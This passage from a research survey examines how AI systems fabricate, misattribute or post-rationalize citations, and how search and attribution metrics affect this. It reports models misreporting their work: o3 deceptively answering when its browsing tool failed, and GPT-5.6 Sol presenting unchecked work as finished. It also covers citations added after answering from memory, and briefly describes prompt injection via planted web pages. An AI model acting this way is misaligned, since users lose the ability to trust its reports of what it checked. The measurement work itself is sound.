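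In an earlier audit for *The Lancet*, Topaz and several colleagues counted invented references individually. According to ThePrint, they found 4,046 among 97.1 million references in biomedical papers from January 2023 to mid-February 2026. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one paper in 2,828 cited a non-existent work in 2023, rising to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

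That total is far smaller than Zhao and colleagues' estimate, although it covers a longer period. One reason is probably that the Lancet audit excluded references without PubMed identifiers, a limitation reported in Practical Neurology. An invented work has no identifier of its own, so the audit would include it only if the reference carried another paper's identifier. The audit also estimated how many of the references it flagged were actually invented, but not how many inventions it missed, so it is weak evidence of the total, though good evidence of a steep rise.

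Invented references also appear in papers at computer science conferences, even though researchers in the field should know that models produce them. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) found that about one in twenty papers at the 2025 NeurIPS and USENIX Security conferences had at least two references that were probably invented. They counted real works cited with a largely wrong list of authors as invented, whereas Zhao and colleagues would have accepted them.

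Existing checks stop few of these references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of invented references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. They also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints containing unmatched references with their published journal versions, and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained after peer review. Cost can hardly be the reason, because Russinovich and colleagues' software checked one conference's papers for about four cents each.

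### What a search changes

In retrieval-augmented generation, the model turns the question into a search query, a search engine ranks the matching pages, and software adds passages from some of them to the model's input. The model can then copy from these passages when it writes its answer and attaches links.

Copying a title is much easier than reconstructing it, but the model still writes the reference piece by piece and may alter it. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that a model connected to a database can corrupt the records it retrieves. Topaz and colleagues suggest that the database should supply the whole record, so that the model doesn't have to fill in missing co-authors.

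Models also invent web addresses. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links in answers from ten search-enabled systems. They classed a link as invented if the page failed to load and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had never saved it. By this measure, 3% to 13% of the links were invented.

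The test included two research agents, systems that run many searches and write a long report. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agent gave about 113 links per question and invented 13.3% of them, while OpenAI's gave 41 and invented 3.5%. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has opened, though they could not inspect either system. They call their rates conservative, but some may be too high, because a real page that the archive had never saved would count as an invention.

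Dead links are easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a short program that tests links, the share of dead links in the final answers fell below 1% for all three, including a drop from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1. The smaller GPT-5 nano did worse because it kept proposing links that the program had flagged. The program does not catch working links to irrelevant pages.

### The same model with and without search

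The fairest way to test whether search reduces fabricated claims is to give one model the same questions with and without it. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety report on that model, includes such a test. The questions came from two public sets. FActScore asks for biographies of notable people, and LongFact asks for detailed answers about specific subjects or broad concepts. Another OpenAI model, o3, split the answers into claims and checked each one on the web. The results are in two charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

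Fan and colleagues' main benchmark is a harder test, with 950 opening questions on law, medical guidelines, research papers and programming, each with two follow-ups. The model must cite a source for its factual claims, and an automatic judge reads the source in full where it can. A claim fails if the cited work doesn't exist, if the answer gets the work's details wrong, or if the work doesn't support the claim. A programming answer fails if it uses software packages or functions that don't exist.

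| What counts as an error | Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim in a biography (FActScore) | GPT-5 thinking | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| | o3 | 24.2% | 5.7% |
| False claim about a specific subject (LongFact) | GPT-5 thinking | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| | o3 | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| Failed claim or programming answer (HalluHard, all subjects) | GPT-5.2 thinking | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 30.2% |
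| Cited work missing or wrong (HalluHard, research questions) | GPT-5.2 thinking | 28.1% | 6.4% |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 7.0% |

Search reduced the average error rate in every comparison. Errors fell most, by about three quarters or more, in biographies and in whether a cited work was real, both of which a model can check by looking them up. There was a similar gain on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 thinking got 55% right without the web, and Fan and colleagues reported 95.1% with search.

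A better model can matter more than search, since GPT-5 thinking without search made fewer errors than o3 with search in both of OpenAI's tests. GPT-5's good offline results don't extend to references, however. Human Progress quotes the researcher Akari Asai as saying that GPT-5 without internet access got 39% of its citations wrong, about half as many as GPT-4o.

The rates in the HalluHard rows are much higher partly because Fan and colleagues chose obscure material, and partly because a true statement still fails if its source doesn't support it. They are not estimates of how often the models say something false. OpenAI's rates may be too low because the grader checked claims against the same web the models had searched, so a mistake that many sites repeat could pass as correct.

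In two HalluHard subject areas, search did not bring the expected improvement. With search, GPT-5.2's error rate on law rose from 33.5% to 35.6%, and Claude Opus 4.5's on programming rose from 25.7% to 29.0%. Both increases are small enough to be due to chance.

Most of the errors that remain when models can search involve real sources. On research questions, the cited work failed to support the claim 51.6% of the time for GPT-5.2 with search and 29.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. The models often could not open the PDFs they found, so they wrote about papers they had not read in full. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the conversation.

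OpenAI's more recent *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is less useful on this question because it does not compare results with and without search. In its tests on conversations where users had reported a factual error, GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship model, made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the reported error much less often.

### Searches that go wrong

A model that knows too little about a subject may write a bad search query. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a question about an "MCP", which in AI usually means the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. A model that has never learned the term might search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead. Its answer would then link to real pages that are irrelevant to the question.

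Sometimes a search returns nothing. OpenAI simulated this when testing GPT-5 by switching off the model's browsing tool or making it return error messages. The honest response was to report that the search had failed. OpenAI judged 61% of o3's responses deceptive in this test, compared with 11% for GPT-5 thinking. The newer model had been rewarded in training for reporting when it could not complete a task.

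The problem persisted in July 2026. When OpenAI examined how GPT-5.6 Sol behaves with unreliable tools, it found cases where the model's private reasoning showed that a tool was unavailable, but the final answer could still present unchecked work as finished. OpenAI doesn't say how often this happened. A reader can't tell such a case from a successful search unless the system shows which searches it ran and what they returned.

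### Which pages a model finds

A page can load, match the query and still be a bad source. Suppose a hotel near the invented Harrow Point lighthouse puts up ten web pages that wrongly date the electric light to 1911. Marsh's out-of-print book is not online, so a search returns little besides the hotel's pages. The model then reports 1911 and links to them, even though every step of the retrieval has worked.

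Propagandists can use the same method, and language models have made it cheap to fill many sites with text. The method should work best on subjects few others have written about, because the planted pages have little competition there. Several sites that copy one another can also look like independent confirmation.

Search-enabled models differ greatly in the sources they cite. Rao and colleagues gave GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the same questions from experts in 32 fields. Reddit, a discussion site where anyone can post, supplied 18.2% of GPT-5.1's links and less than 1% of the other two models' links. Since the questions were the same, the difference must come from the models or their search tools. Wikipedia's policy generally excludes self-published sources such as Reddit threads, though a thread may well contain the right answer.

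Fan and colleagues also found that Claude cited encyclopedias much more often than GPT did, while GPT more often cited research papers. They think this probably explains why Claude's sources supported its claims more often. If so, Claude scored better partly because it cited sources that are easy to open and summarise, and a model scores lower for citing original research.

Some planted text is a prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page in the hope that a model reading it will obey them. OpenAI tests its models against known prompt injections that arrive through search results and other tools. GPT-5.1 thinking scored 0.423 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.910, where 1 is a perfect defence. New attacks may succeed more often than known ones. A model that ignores every hidden instruction on the hotel's pages can also still repeat the date, because the user asked it to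 read pages for facts.

Developers can restrict a search to selected sources. A medical tool that searches only an index of journals will not cite a hotel's website, and Asai describes checking against academic databases as a key feature of most AI systems for literature reviews. Wikipedia's source list could serve as a filter for the wider web, but it would miss a new content farm that isn't on the list. Allowing only approved sites would exclude the content farm, but it would also exclude the local newspaper that reported the lighting of the lamp in 1913. Neither Fan and colleagues nor Rao and colleagues compared the same model on the open web and on a restricted list, so their results can't show how much a filter would improve accuracy.

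Scholarly databases are also becoming less reliable for catching invented references. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for works they could not link to any real publication. The entries exist because other papers cite those works. A model that looks up an invented reference there may now find a record of it.

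## Whether the cited source supports the claim

Page 88 of Marsh's invented lighthouse book clearly doesn't support the 1911 date. Other cases are harder to judge, because a source may support only half of a sentence, or support it only after the reader does some arithmetic. Anyone counting failures needs a rule for such cases.

### The "according to" test

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, proposed a rule that several later studies use. They call a statement "attributable to identified sources" (AIS) if it meets two conditions:

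1. The system that produces the statement, s, also supplies a set of passages, P, from some body of text.
2. A generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to P, s", reading s as of a particular time, t.

In the main example, the passage says that George Harrison was born on 25 February 1943 and that his first solo album came out in November 1968. It doesn't state his age, but a reader can fairly say that, according to the passage, he was 25 when the album came out. The time t at which a sentence is said matters when its truth changes over time. For example, "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" was false in 2010 and is true now.

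The annotator must also be able to tell what the sentence means. If a chatbot replies "He was 25 years old", the annotator works out from the conversation who "he" is and when he was 25, then applies the test to the fuller sentence. Some cases remain difficult. For example, a page that gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes supports the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes only if the reader knows that those films make up the trilogy.

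The test doesn't ask whether the model used the passage, and Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of the source to other measures.

### Citation recall and citation precision

In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) turned this test into two scores for a whole answer. Their benchmark, ALCE, replaces the human hearer with an entailment model, a program that classifies whether one text follows from another. The model's output, φ(P, s), is 1 if it classifies the passages P as entailing the sentence s, and 0 otherwise.

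Citation recall is the share of sentences that have at least one citation and whose cited passages, taken together, entail the whole sentence.

Citation precision is the share of citations that do some work. A citation c counts if its sentence passed the recall test and c is not irrelevant. It is irrelevant if both of these hold:

- φ(c, s) = 0, so c does not support the sentence by itself
- φ(the sentence's other citations, s) = 1, so the others support it without c

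Here is an invented answer about Harrow Point:

| Sentence | Citations | What the sources contain |
|---|---|---|
| The harbour board ordered an electric lamp in 1911, and the keeper first lit it in 1913. | Marsh's book; a tourist board page | Marsh gives both dates. The tourist page gives neither. |
| A Birmingham firm made the lamp, and a steamer delivered it. | The firm's catalogue; the harbour log | The catalogue lists the lamp. The log records the delivery. |
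| Sailors could see it from twenty miles away, and wrecks fell by half. | A 1913 newspaper | The newspaper gives the distance but does not mention wrecks. |
| The last keeper retired in 1968. | None | The tourist page happens to give this date. |

The first two of the four sentences pass, so recall is 2/4, or 50%. Of the five citations, Marsh, the catalogue and the log count, so precision is 3/5, or 60%. The catalogue and the log each confirm only half of their sentence, but neither is irrelevant, because removing either would leave the sentence without full support. The tourist page doesn't count because it is irrelevant, and the newspaper doesn't count because its sentence failed.

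Gao and colleagues report a strong correlation between their scores and human judgements, but acknowledge that the precision rule overlooks partial support. A reader might well give the newspaper some credit.

### How often Wikipedia passes

Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, applied a similar test to 1,485 English biographies. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, split the articles into atomic claims. Nearly 100,000 of these came from sentences in the body of the articles that cited a source anyone could open online. For each of these claims, the model picked up to three sentences from the cited source and scored how well they supported it, from −1 for refutation to 1 for full support. Claims that scored zero or below counted as unsupported.

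In the 256 biographies behind the main results, the open sources did not support 26.5% of the body claims. The team also checked each article's opening summary against its body, since Wikipedia's guidelines advise against putting significant information only in the summary. The body did not support 19.3% of the summary claims, often because a date or place of birth or death appeared only in the summary.

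The 26.5% figure may overstate how often Wikipedia's sources fail to support its claims, and it is not an error rate. A sentence may cite both a web page and a printed book, and the study would count its claims as unsupported if only the book contained them. Walden and colleagues found that many Wikipedia articles rely heavily on books and paywalled articles, which are legitimate sources but hard for most readers to check either.

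Other choices in the study's design favour Wikipedia. The study counted any score above zero as support, however weak, and left out sentences with no footnote of their own. Walden and colleagues suspect the support rate would be lower across all the sentences that need a source. They also chose biographies because these tend to contain simple, uncontroversial facts.

Whether a source supports a claim is also partly a matter of opinion. When three of the researchers judged 160 claims, their agreement was only moderate (0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). GPT-4o-mini agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another.

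### SIDE and the footnotes most likely to fail

If roughly a quarter of claims in biographies lack support from an open source, editors need a way to decide which footnotes to read first. *Improving Wikipedia Verifiability with AI* (Petroni, Broscheit and colleagues, 2022) presents SIDE, a system that ranks footnotes and proposes replacements.

SIDE starts with the sentence before a footnote, along with some context such as the article's title. It searches 134 million web pages saved in August 2019 for relevant passages, using one method that matches words and another that matches meaning. A model then scores how well each passage supports the claim, and each page gets the score of its best passage. If a new page scores higher than the one the article cites, SIDE suggests it as a replacement.

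The scoring model was trained on millions of existing footnotes to rank the page editors had cited above the pages the search had found. Some of those footnotes were bad, but the method works as long as most of them are better than the alternatives.

Petroni and colleagues tested the scores on a mix of citations that volunteers had tagged as failing verification and citations from featured articles. When the threshold was strict enough to catch only 15% of the failed citations, about 90% of the citations it flagged had the tag. Looking for short web addresses, a much cruder method, also did well. Failed citations often link to a newspaper's front page instead of a particular article.

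Crowdworkers then compared SIDE's suggestions with the existing sources, without knowing which was which. For the 10% of citations that SIDE rated worst, they preferred its suggestion 70% of the time. But they often disagreed with one another, and they saw only one passage from each source. The researchers took a closer look at 136 citations in which the workers had found no evidence:

- 41.3% did lack any evidence.
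- 18.2% had evidence for part of the claim.
- 30.2% fully supported the claim, in one passage or across several.
- 7.1% had the evidence outside the text that the software had collected, for example in a video.
- 3.2% were behind a paywall.

In a smaller test, 43 Wikipedia users could read the full sources. They chose the existing citation 16% of the time and SIDE's suggestion 26% of the time, and often rejected both. The researchers picked citations that SIDE had flagged as likely to fail, so these percentages are not estimates for Wikipedia as a whole. SIDE's suggestions are also limited to English web pages, so they can't include Marsh's book even when it is the best source.

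### Early audits of AI answers

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) borrowed the word "verifiability" from Wikipedia and tested four AI search engines of early 2023: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. They sent each one 1,450 queries, including past Google searches, Reddit questions and Oxford entrance exam essays. Thirty-four people judged the answers with the AIS test. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

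Liu and colleagues expected a source for every statement about the world, even "The Pope is Catholic", which a Wikipedia editor could leave uncited as common knowledge. They also found that answers with more accurate citations tended to seem less helpful (a correlation of −0.96). They attribute this to some engines copying closely from web pages, which kept the citations accurate but brought in irrelevant text.

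In medicine, a system called SourceCheckup automates the whole test. A model writes questions from medical texts, and the model under test answers them, giving web addresses as sources. Software then splits the answer into separate medical facts, and GPT-4 checks whether the source contains each one. The prompts in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), an early version of the study, allow only two verdicts, "found" and "not found". According to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, GPT-4's verdicts matched the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with one another.

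The published version, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), covers seven models, 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses contained at least one statement that their sources did not support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the responses contained at least one of them. The range is probably wide because the models got their sources in different ways. In the early version of the paper, most models had no search tool and had to supply web addresses from memory.

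The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University ran a different kind of test, described in the Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. Researchers chose excerpts from news articles by hand and asked eight AI search tools to identify the article each one came from. Fortune (2025) reports that the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly and rarely expressed uncertainty. The test measures whether a tool can trace a quotation to its origin, and a tool that fails at this may still cite pages that support what it writes.

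### Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, reach far more people than any of these tools. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, entered 55,393 trending searches from a US location in March and April 2026 and received 7,583 overviews. Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, split the overviews into 98,020 atomic claims and compared each claim with the text of all the pages its overview cited.

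| Verdict | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| A cited page supports the claim explicitly | 84.6% |
| Cited pages support it in broader or vaguer terms | 4.4% |
| No cited page mentions it | 7.0% |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| The cited pages disagree with one another | 1.4% |

The first two rows count as support and total 89.0%. In one of the contradictions, an overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, while a cited page explained that the spacecraft would loop around it without entering orbit.

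An overview contains about 13 claims on average, so even a modest failure rate leaves most overviews with at least one unsupported claim. Only 41.9% of the overviews had support for every claim.

Two people checked 100 of the verdicts, 20 of each kind, and ended up disagreeing with the model on only two. Both times, the model's verdict was too favorable. Missing source text creates more uncertainty. The software did not collect pages from social media and video sites. If those pages supported every claim judged unsupported or contradicted in the overviews that cited them, the total failure rate would fall from 11.0% to 5.3%. Weather pages had also changed by the time the software read them, so a correct forecast could fail the check, which is why the time t in the AIS definition matters in practice.

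The check may also have missed some errors. In a sample of 100 overviews, the splitting step missed about 17% of the facts, so the judge did not assess them. About half of the searches were about sport, so the overall rate may not hold for typical Google searches. The support rate for health was higher than average, at 94.8%.

### Research agents

Agents that write long reports from many searches have generally scored lower. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models in an agent with web search and used a model judge to compare each sentence with each page it cited. They report using 130 questions, but their success rates are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests each model answered about 30.

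For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. Much smaller shares of citations supported the sentence they were attached to, from 38.9% for GPT-5 Mini to 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5. A reader who clicks a link and skims the page will therefore usually see something relevant and may not notice when the specific fact is missing.

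Onweller and colleagues then varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150. As the limit rose, the support rate fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. They attribute this to information overload, but the scoring may explain some of it. A report that draws on more pages is likely to have more sentences that combine several of them, and such a sentence can fail when checked against each page separately even if the pages together support it. The figures for two calls may also be imprecise, since an agent with that limit probably cites few pages.

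In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) tried to find where claims lose the support of their sources in three open-source research systems. In these systems, some models read web pages and take notes, and another, the orchestrator, assembles the final report. On 20 research questions, citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit.

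The team compared each model's output with its input. Summaries of a single page were mostly sound, with errors in 0.9% of the sentences sampled from MS-Agent's summaries. AI-Q summarized all the pages from a search together, and 62.0% of the sampled sentences had errors.

The low scores also had different causes. Nearly all the errors that MS-Agent's orchestrator introduced were in the citations, and some footnotes pointed to the system's internal notes instead of a web page. The sentences with those footnotes may well have matched a page the system had read. In TrajectoryKit, which ran on a small model, 95% of the errors in the final reports were inventions. A typical one was a precise statistic with a link to a source that didn't contain it. Both failures count equally in a recall score, although an invented statistic is much worse than a misplaced footnote.

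Hirsch and colleagues then told AI-Q's orchestrator not to use information that lacked a citation. On 50 questions, recall rose from 64.5% to 69.6%. The standard errors were between three and four points, so the improvement could be due to chance.

### How the rules change the score

The invented Harrow Point answer would score very differently under the methods used in several of these studies. Its four sentences contain seven atomic claims, two in each of the first three and one in the last.

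| What has to pass | Result |
|---|---|
| Each sentence, against each of its citations separately (similar to Onweller and colleagues) | 1 of 5 pairs, 20% |
| Each sentence, against its own citations together (Gao and colleagues) | 2 of 4, 50% |
| Each atomic claim, against its sentence's citations | 5 of 7, 71% |
| The same, leaving out sentences with no citation (similar to Walden and colleagues) | 5 of 6, 83% |
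| Each atomic claim, against every page the answer cites (Xu and colleagues) | 6 of 7, 86% |

Splitting the claims helps because the twenty-mile claim no longer fails along with the one about wrecks. Pooling the pages helps because the tourist page contains the keeper's retirement date, even though the answer cites that page for something else. But a reader who wanted to check the date would have to open every source.

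Precision depends on the rules too. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a paper on training research agents, the judge is instructed to accept a citation if it supports "some key points" of the statement. Under that rule, the newspaper would pass, and the invented answer's precision would rise from 60% to 80%. The difference can be as large with real answers. In *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024), the precision of GPT-3.5 Turbo's citations was 39.5% by ALCE's rules and 72.3% by the paper's own.

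Results also vary with the choice of judge. Hirsch and colleagues used GPT-5 mini, which matched the human label on 76% of 50 sentences, with labels that included several kinds of error. Onweller and colleagues adjusted their judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand, but do not report an agreement rate.

Both teams took questions from DeepResearch Bench, a public set of research tasks. Rao and colleagues report that, under the benchmark's own scoring method, citation accuracy was 78% for OpenAI's research agent and 94% for Claude with search. On DRACO, a set of 100 tasks based on real use of Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. Both the systems and the judges differed, so readers can't tell from these figures how much each affected the scores.

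There is no standard for determining whether a cited source supports a claim. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) reviewed 134 papers on generating text with evidence and found 300 evaluation metrics.

### Comparing the figures

Some of the rise from 51.5% in 2023 to 89.0% in 2026 is probably progress in AI search, but the two studies also measured support differently. Liu and colleagues judged each whole sentence against its own citations, while Xu and colleagues judged atomic claims against all the cited pages. Switching from the first method to the second is enough on its own to raise the invented answer's score from 50% to 86%.

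In Google's overviews, 89.0% of claims passed, compared with 73.5% in Wikipedia biographies, but these figures don't show that the overviews are better sourced. Overviews had a median of eight references, and a claim could pass if any page the software had read supported it. A Wikipedia claim passed only if the sources attached to its own sentence supported it. Google's system mostly cites web pages, whereas a biography may depend on a book that the software can't read. The subjects and the judges were also different.

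SIDE's test with Wikipedia users came closer to a fair comparison, because people judged sources chosen by a human and by a machine for the same claim. But it covered only citations that SIDE had already flagged as doubtful, and it compared sources for sentences written by people, not for answers written by a model. To compare Wikipedia with AI answers properly, researchers would have to apply the same judge and rules to both, on the same subjects, and have someone read the cited books.

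### Supported claims that are false

A model that dates the Harrow Point light to 1911 and cites the hotel's page passes all these tests, although the date is wrong.

A correct answer can also cite sources that don't support it. In one of Gao and colleagues' experiments, ChatGPT answered questions from its parameters alone, and a search tool then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. Citation recall was 26.7%, compared with 73.6% when the model read the passages before answering. Yet the answers contained nearly the same share of the correct facts, 38.3% without the passages and 40.4% with them. Gao and colleagues also note that a system could get almost perfect citation scores by copying the top search result and citing it, even if that result didn't answer the question.

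Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the sites an overview cited had little to do with whether those sites supported its claims. A developer who restricts a model to reputable sites still has to check the model's claims against them.

Some researchers therefore treat the choice of source as a separate requirement. In *CryptoAnalystBench*, Eswaran, Golev and colleagues (2026) ask whether a model has cited the right source when several conflict. They study cryptocurrency, where a page from last week may fully support a price that is now badly wrong. In medicine, *When fluency outpaces provenance* addresses whether a source is adequate for the reader's intended use, which depends on factors such as the study's design, its age and the people it covered. For example, a trial in adults may fully support a sentence about a drug's safety but be a poor guide for a parent deciding whether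 to give the drug to a child.

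## Whether the model used the source it cites

Suppose a model writes that the keeper at Harrow Point first lit the electric lamp in 1913 and cites page 88 of Marsh's book, which gives that date. The citation passes every test of support, but it doesn't show whether the model took the date from the page or produced it from its parameters and added the citation afterwards.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls the second process post-rationalization. It defines a citation as faithful if the model retrieved the document and the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. (Other papers use "faithfulness" for support alone.) In the paper's example, a model already knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany and gives that answer. One retrieved document states this fact and another only praises Berlin's nightlife.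 If the model chooses a citation by matching words, it might cite either. Only the first citation would be correct, but neither document contributed to the answer.

### Writing first and finding a source later

An essay on Wikipedia says new editors work "backward" when they write an article before looking for sources. It advises them to find several independent sources, choose the best three and base the draft on those, adding citations as they go. Even when editors add a footnote later, Wikipedia's references dos and don'ts tells them not to cite a source they haven't seen. Under a 2006 version of Wikipedia's page on citing sources, an editor who finds a fact on a web page that credits a book must mention the web page in the citation unless they have checked the book.

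Some research agents break this rule by design, because the model that writes the report works only from another model's notes. Hirsch and colleagues tried giving the writing model in Nvidia's AI-Q raw snippets from the cited pages instead of summaries.

A footnote added after the sentence is written can still be a useful check. An editor who has written 1911 and then reads Marsh will see 1913 and can correct the sentence. A model that searches only for sources that agree with its answer may cite the hotel's website and pass over Marsh. If a system retrieves documents only after writing its answer, its citations can't be faithful, because the documents couldn't have affected the text. Schreieder and colleagues found that 18% of the approaches using outside evidence worked this way.

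Even when the source supports the claim, an auditor wants to know whether the model used it, because that affects how the system will behave next time. If an online source corrects a date, a model that relies on the page will give the new date, while a model that answers from its parameters may repeat the old one and link to a page that now contradicts it. An audit limited to famous subjects could also find excellent citations because the model had learned the answers in training, and so overestimate the system's reliability on obscure subjects, where the model has to depend on its sources.

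### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. The model answered real users' questions using five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then took a short phrase for which the model had cited a passage, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage, and asked again. The phrase alone states no fact, so if the model now cites the altered passage for it, the model is probably just matching words.

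Among new answers that repeated the phrase, Command R+ cited the altered passage 12% of the time when it came from a random document. The figure was 57% for passages the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else. Because the researchers had planted text to provoke the error, the 57% doesn't estimate how often the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful.

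In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open-weight model. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary.

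They also added a control, which subtracts the citations that the passage would have received anyway:

effect of planting = share citing the passage with the planted words − share citing it without them

The effect for retrieved passages that the model had not cited was 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% on three sets of questions with Wikipedia passages, and 2.9% on a set with other web text. The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. All of these passages had a citation somewhere in the answer before planting, so Khan and Bhuyan's finding that 79% to 90% had one afterwards does not show that planting caused the citations.

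The same study tested three search agents that developers had trained from this Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the original, and one did slightly worse on the web text. The study was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller improvement.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another possible explanation, that citing the altered passage might count as following instructions. They had told the model to answer from the passages, and the altered one now contained the claim's words. This explanation fits the Ledger case poorly, because the planted words stop before naming the role. But planting words mainly tests how a model chooses its citation. The model may well have taken Ledger's name from the right article and then attached the wrong citation number.

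### Changing the facts in the source

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether a model's claim came from the retrieved passages or from memory, meaning the model's parameters. They picked a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked again. They counted the claim as coming from the passages if the model gave the false number, and from memory if it gave the original.

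When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B repeated 1967. When they dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, it answered 1037 but still cited two of the passages.

Across six open-weight models, the share of claims that came from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. In the Qwen family, this share tended to rise with model size, reaching 13.3% at 14 billion parameters. In the four largest models, between 89% and 100% of the claims from memory had a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages. None of these models is close to the current frontier, and the method covers only claims that contain a number.

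The rates also depend on how implausible the false date is. For the largest Qwen model, 8.5% of claims came from memory when the date moved by two to five years, and 17.6% when it moved by 120 to 200 years. A model should reject an absurd date, so the smaller change gives the better estimate. In about a quarter of cases at the default setting, this model repeated the false date but added a warning that it looked wrong. Abbas and colleagues counted these claims as coming from the passages.

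Small oversights can distort this kind of test. The researchers first changed each passage's text but not its title, where a model could still read the true date. Fixing this reduced the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

A harder problem is that the test makes the passage contradict the model's parameters, when the two usually agree. When they agree, either may be enough to produce the date. Qwen2.5-7B could give the original value without any passages for 220 of the claims, yet it followed the altered passages in 191 of them. This shows that the model usually followed the passage when the two conflicted, but it doesn't show which one the model used when they agreed.

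### Removing passages and measuring their contribution

A simpler test is to delete Marsh's page and see whether the date changes. If the date disappears, the answer depended on that page, but if it stays, the model may have taken it from another page or from its own parameters. *ProvenAI* (2026) describes a system that runs this test on each retrieved document and scores the result separately from whether the answer is correct and whether it cites the expected documents.

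ContextCite, a more elaborate method, removes many random combinations of passages and estimates how much each passage contributes to the probability of the output. Abbas and colleagues tested whether it could tell which of Qwen2.5-7B's claims came from the passages and which came from the model's memory. It scored 0.507, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But ContextCite is designed to measure contribution, and a passage can make a claim more likely without being where the model got it.

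The best methods they tried compared the model's predictions at the disputed date with and without the passages, and averaged 0.79. But more than half of the claims flagged by their own version had come from the passages. That version mostly detected what the model already knew rather than what the model used.

Abbas and colleagues also found that entailment models, which are usually used to check citation support, did no better than chance. They argue that this is because a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. That is a sound objection to support checks in ordinary conditions, but it can't explain this result, because the altered passages contradicted the claims from memory. The checkers missed the mismatch between two dates, which a better checker might have caught. With unaltered passages, even a perfect checker couldn't detect that the model had answered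 from memory, because the source does support the claim.

### Looking inside the model

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined the internal computations of Llama-3.1-8B. They asked a question such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other to see which values changed the model's tendency to begin a citation.

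An important signal was the name "Uganda" appearing in both the document and the question. The values at the answer word, "Kampala", were not among the most decisive. Amplifying the parts of the model that favoured citing also restored more than 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on whether the answers were right. This suggests that whether the model cites can be partly independent of how it produces the answer. The evidence comes from one small model and mostly from short questions with a single document, so it may not apply to larger systems.

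### Choosing the evidence before writing

Developers can try to make the model rely on the sources it cites by having it select its evidence first and then write only from that evidence. If the writing step receives only page 88, the date can't have come from another retrieved page, though it could still have come from the model's parameters.

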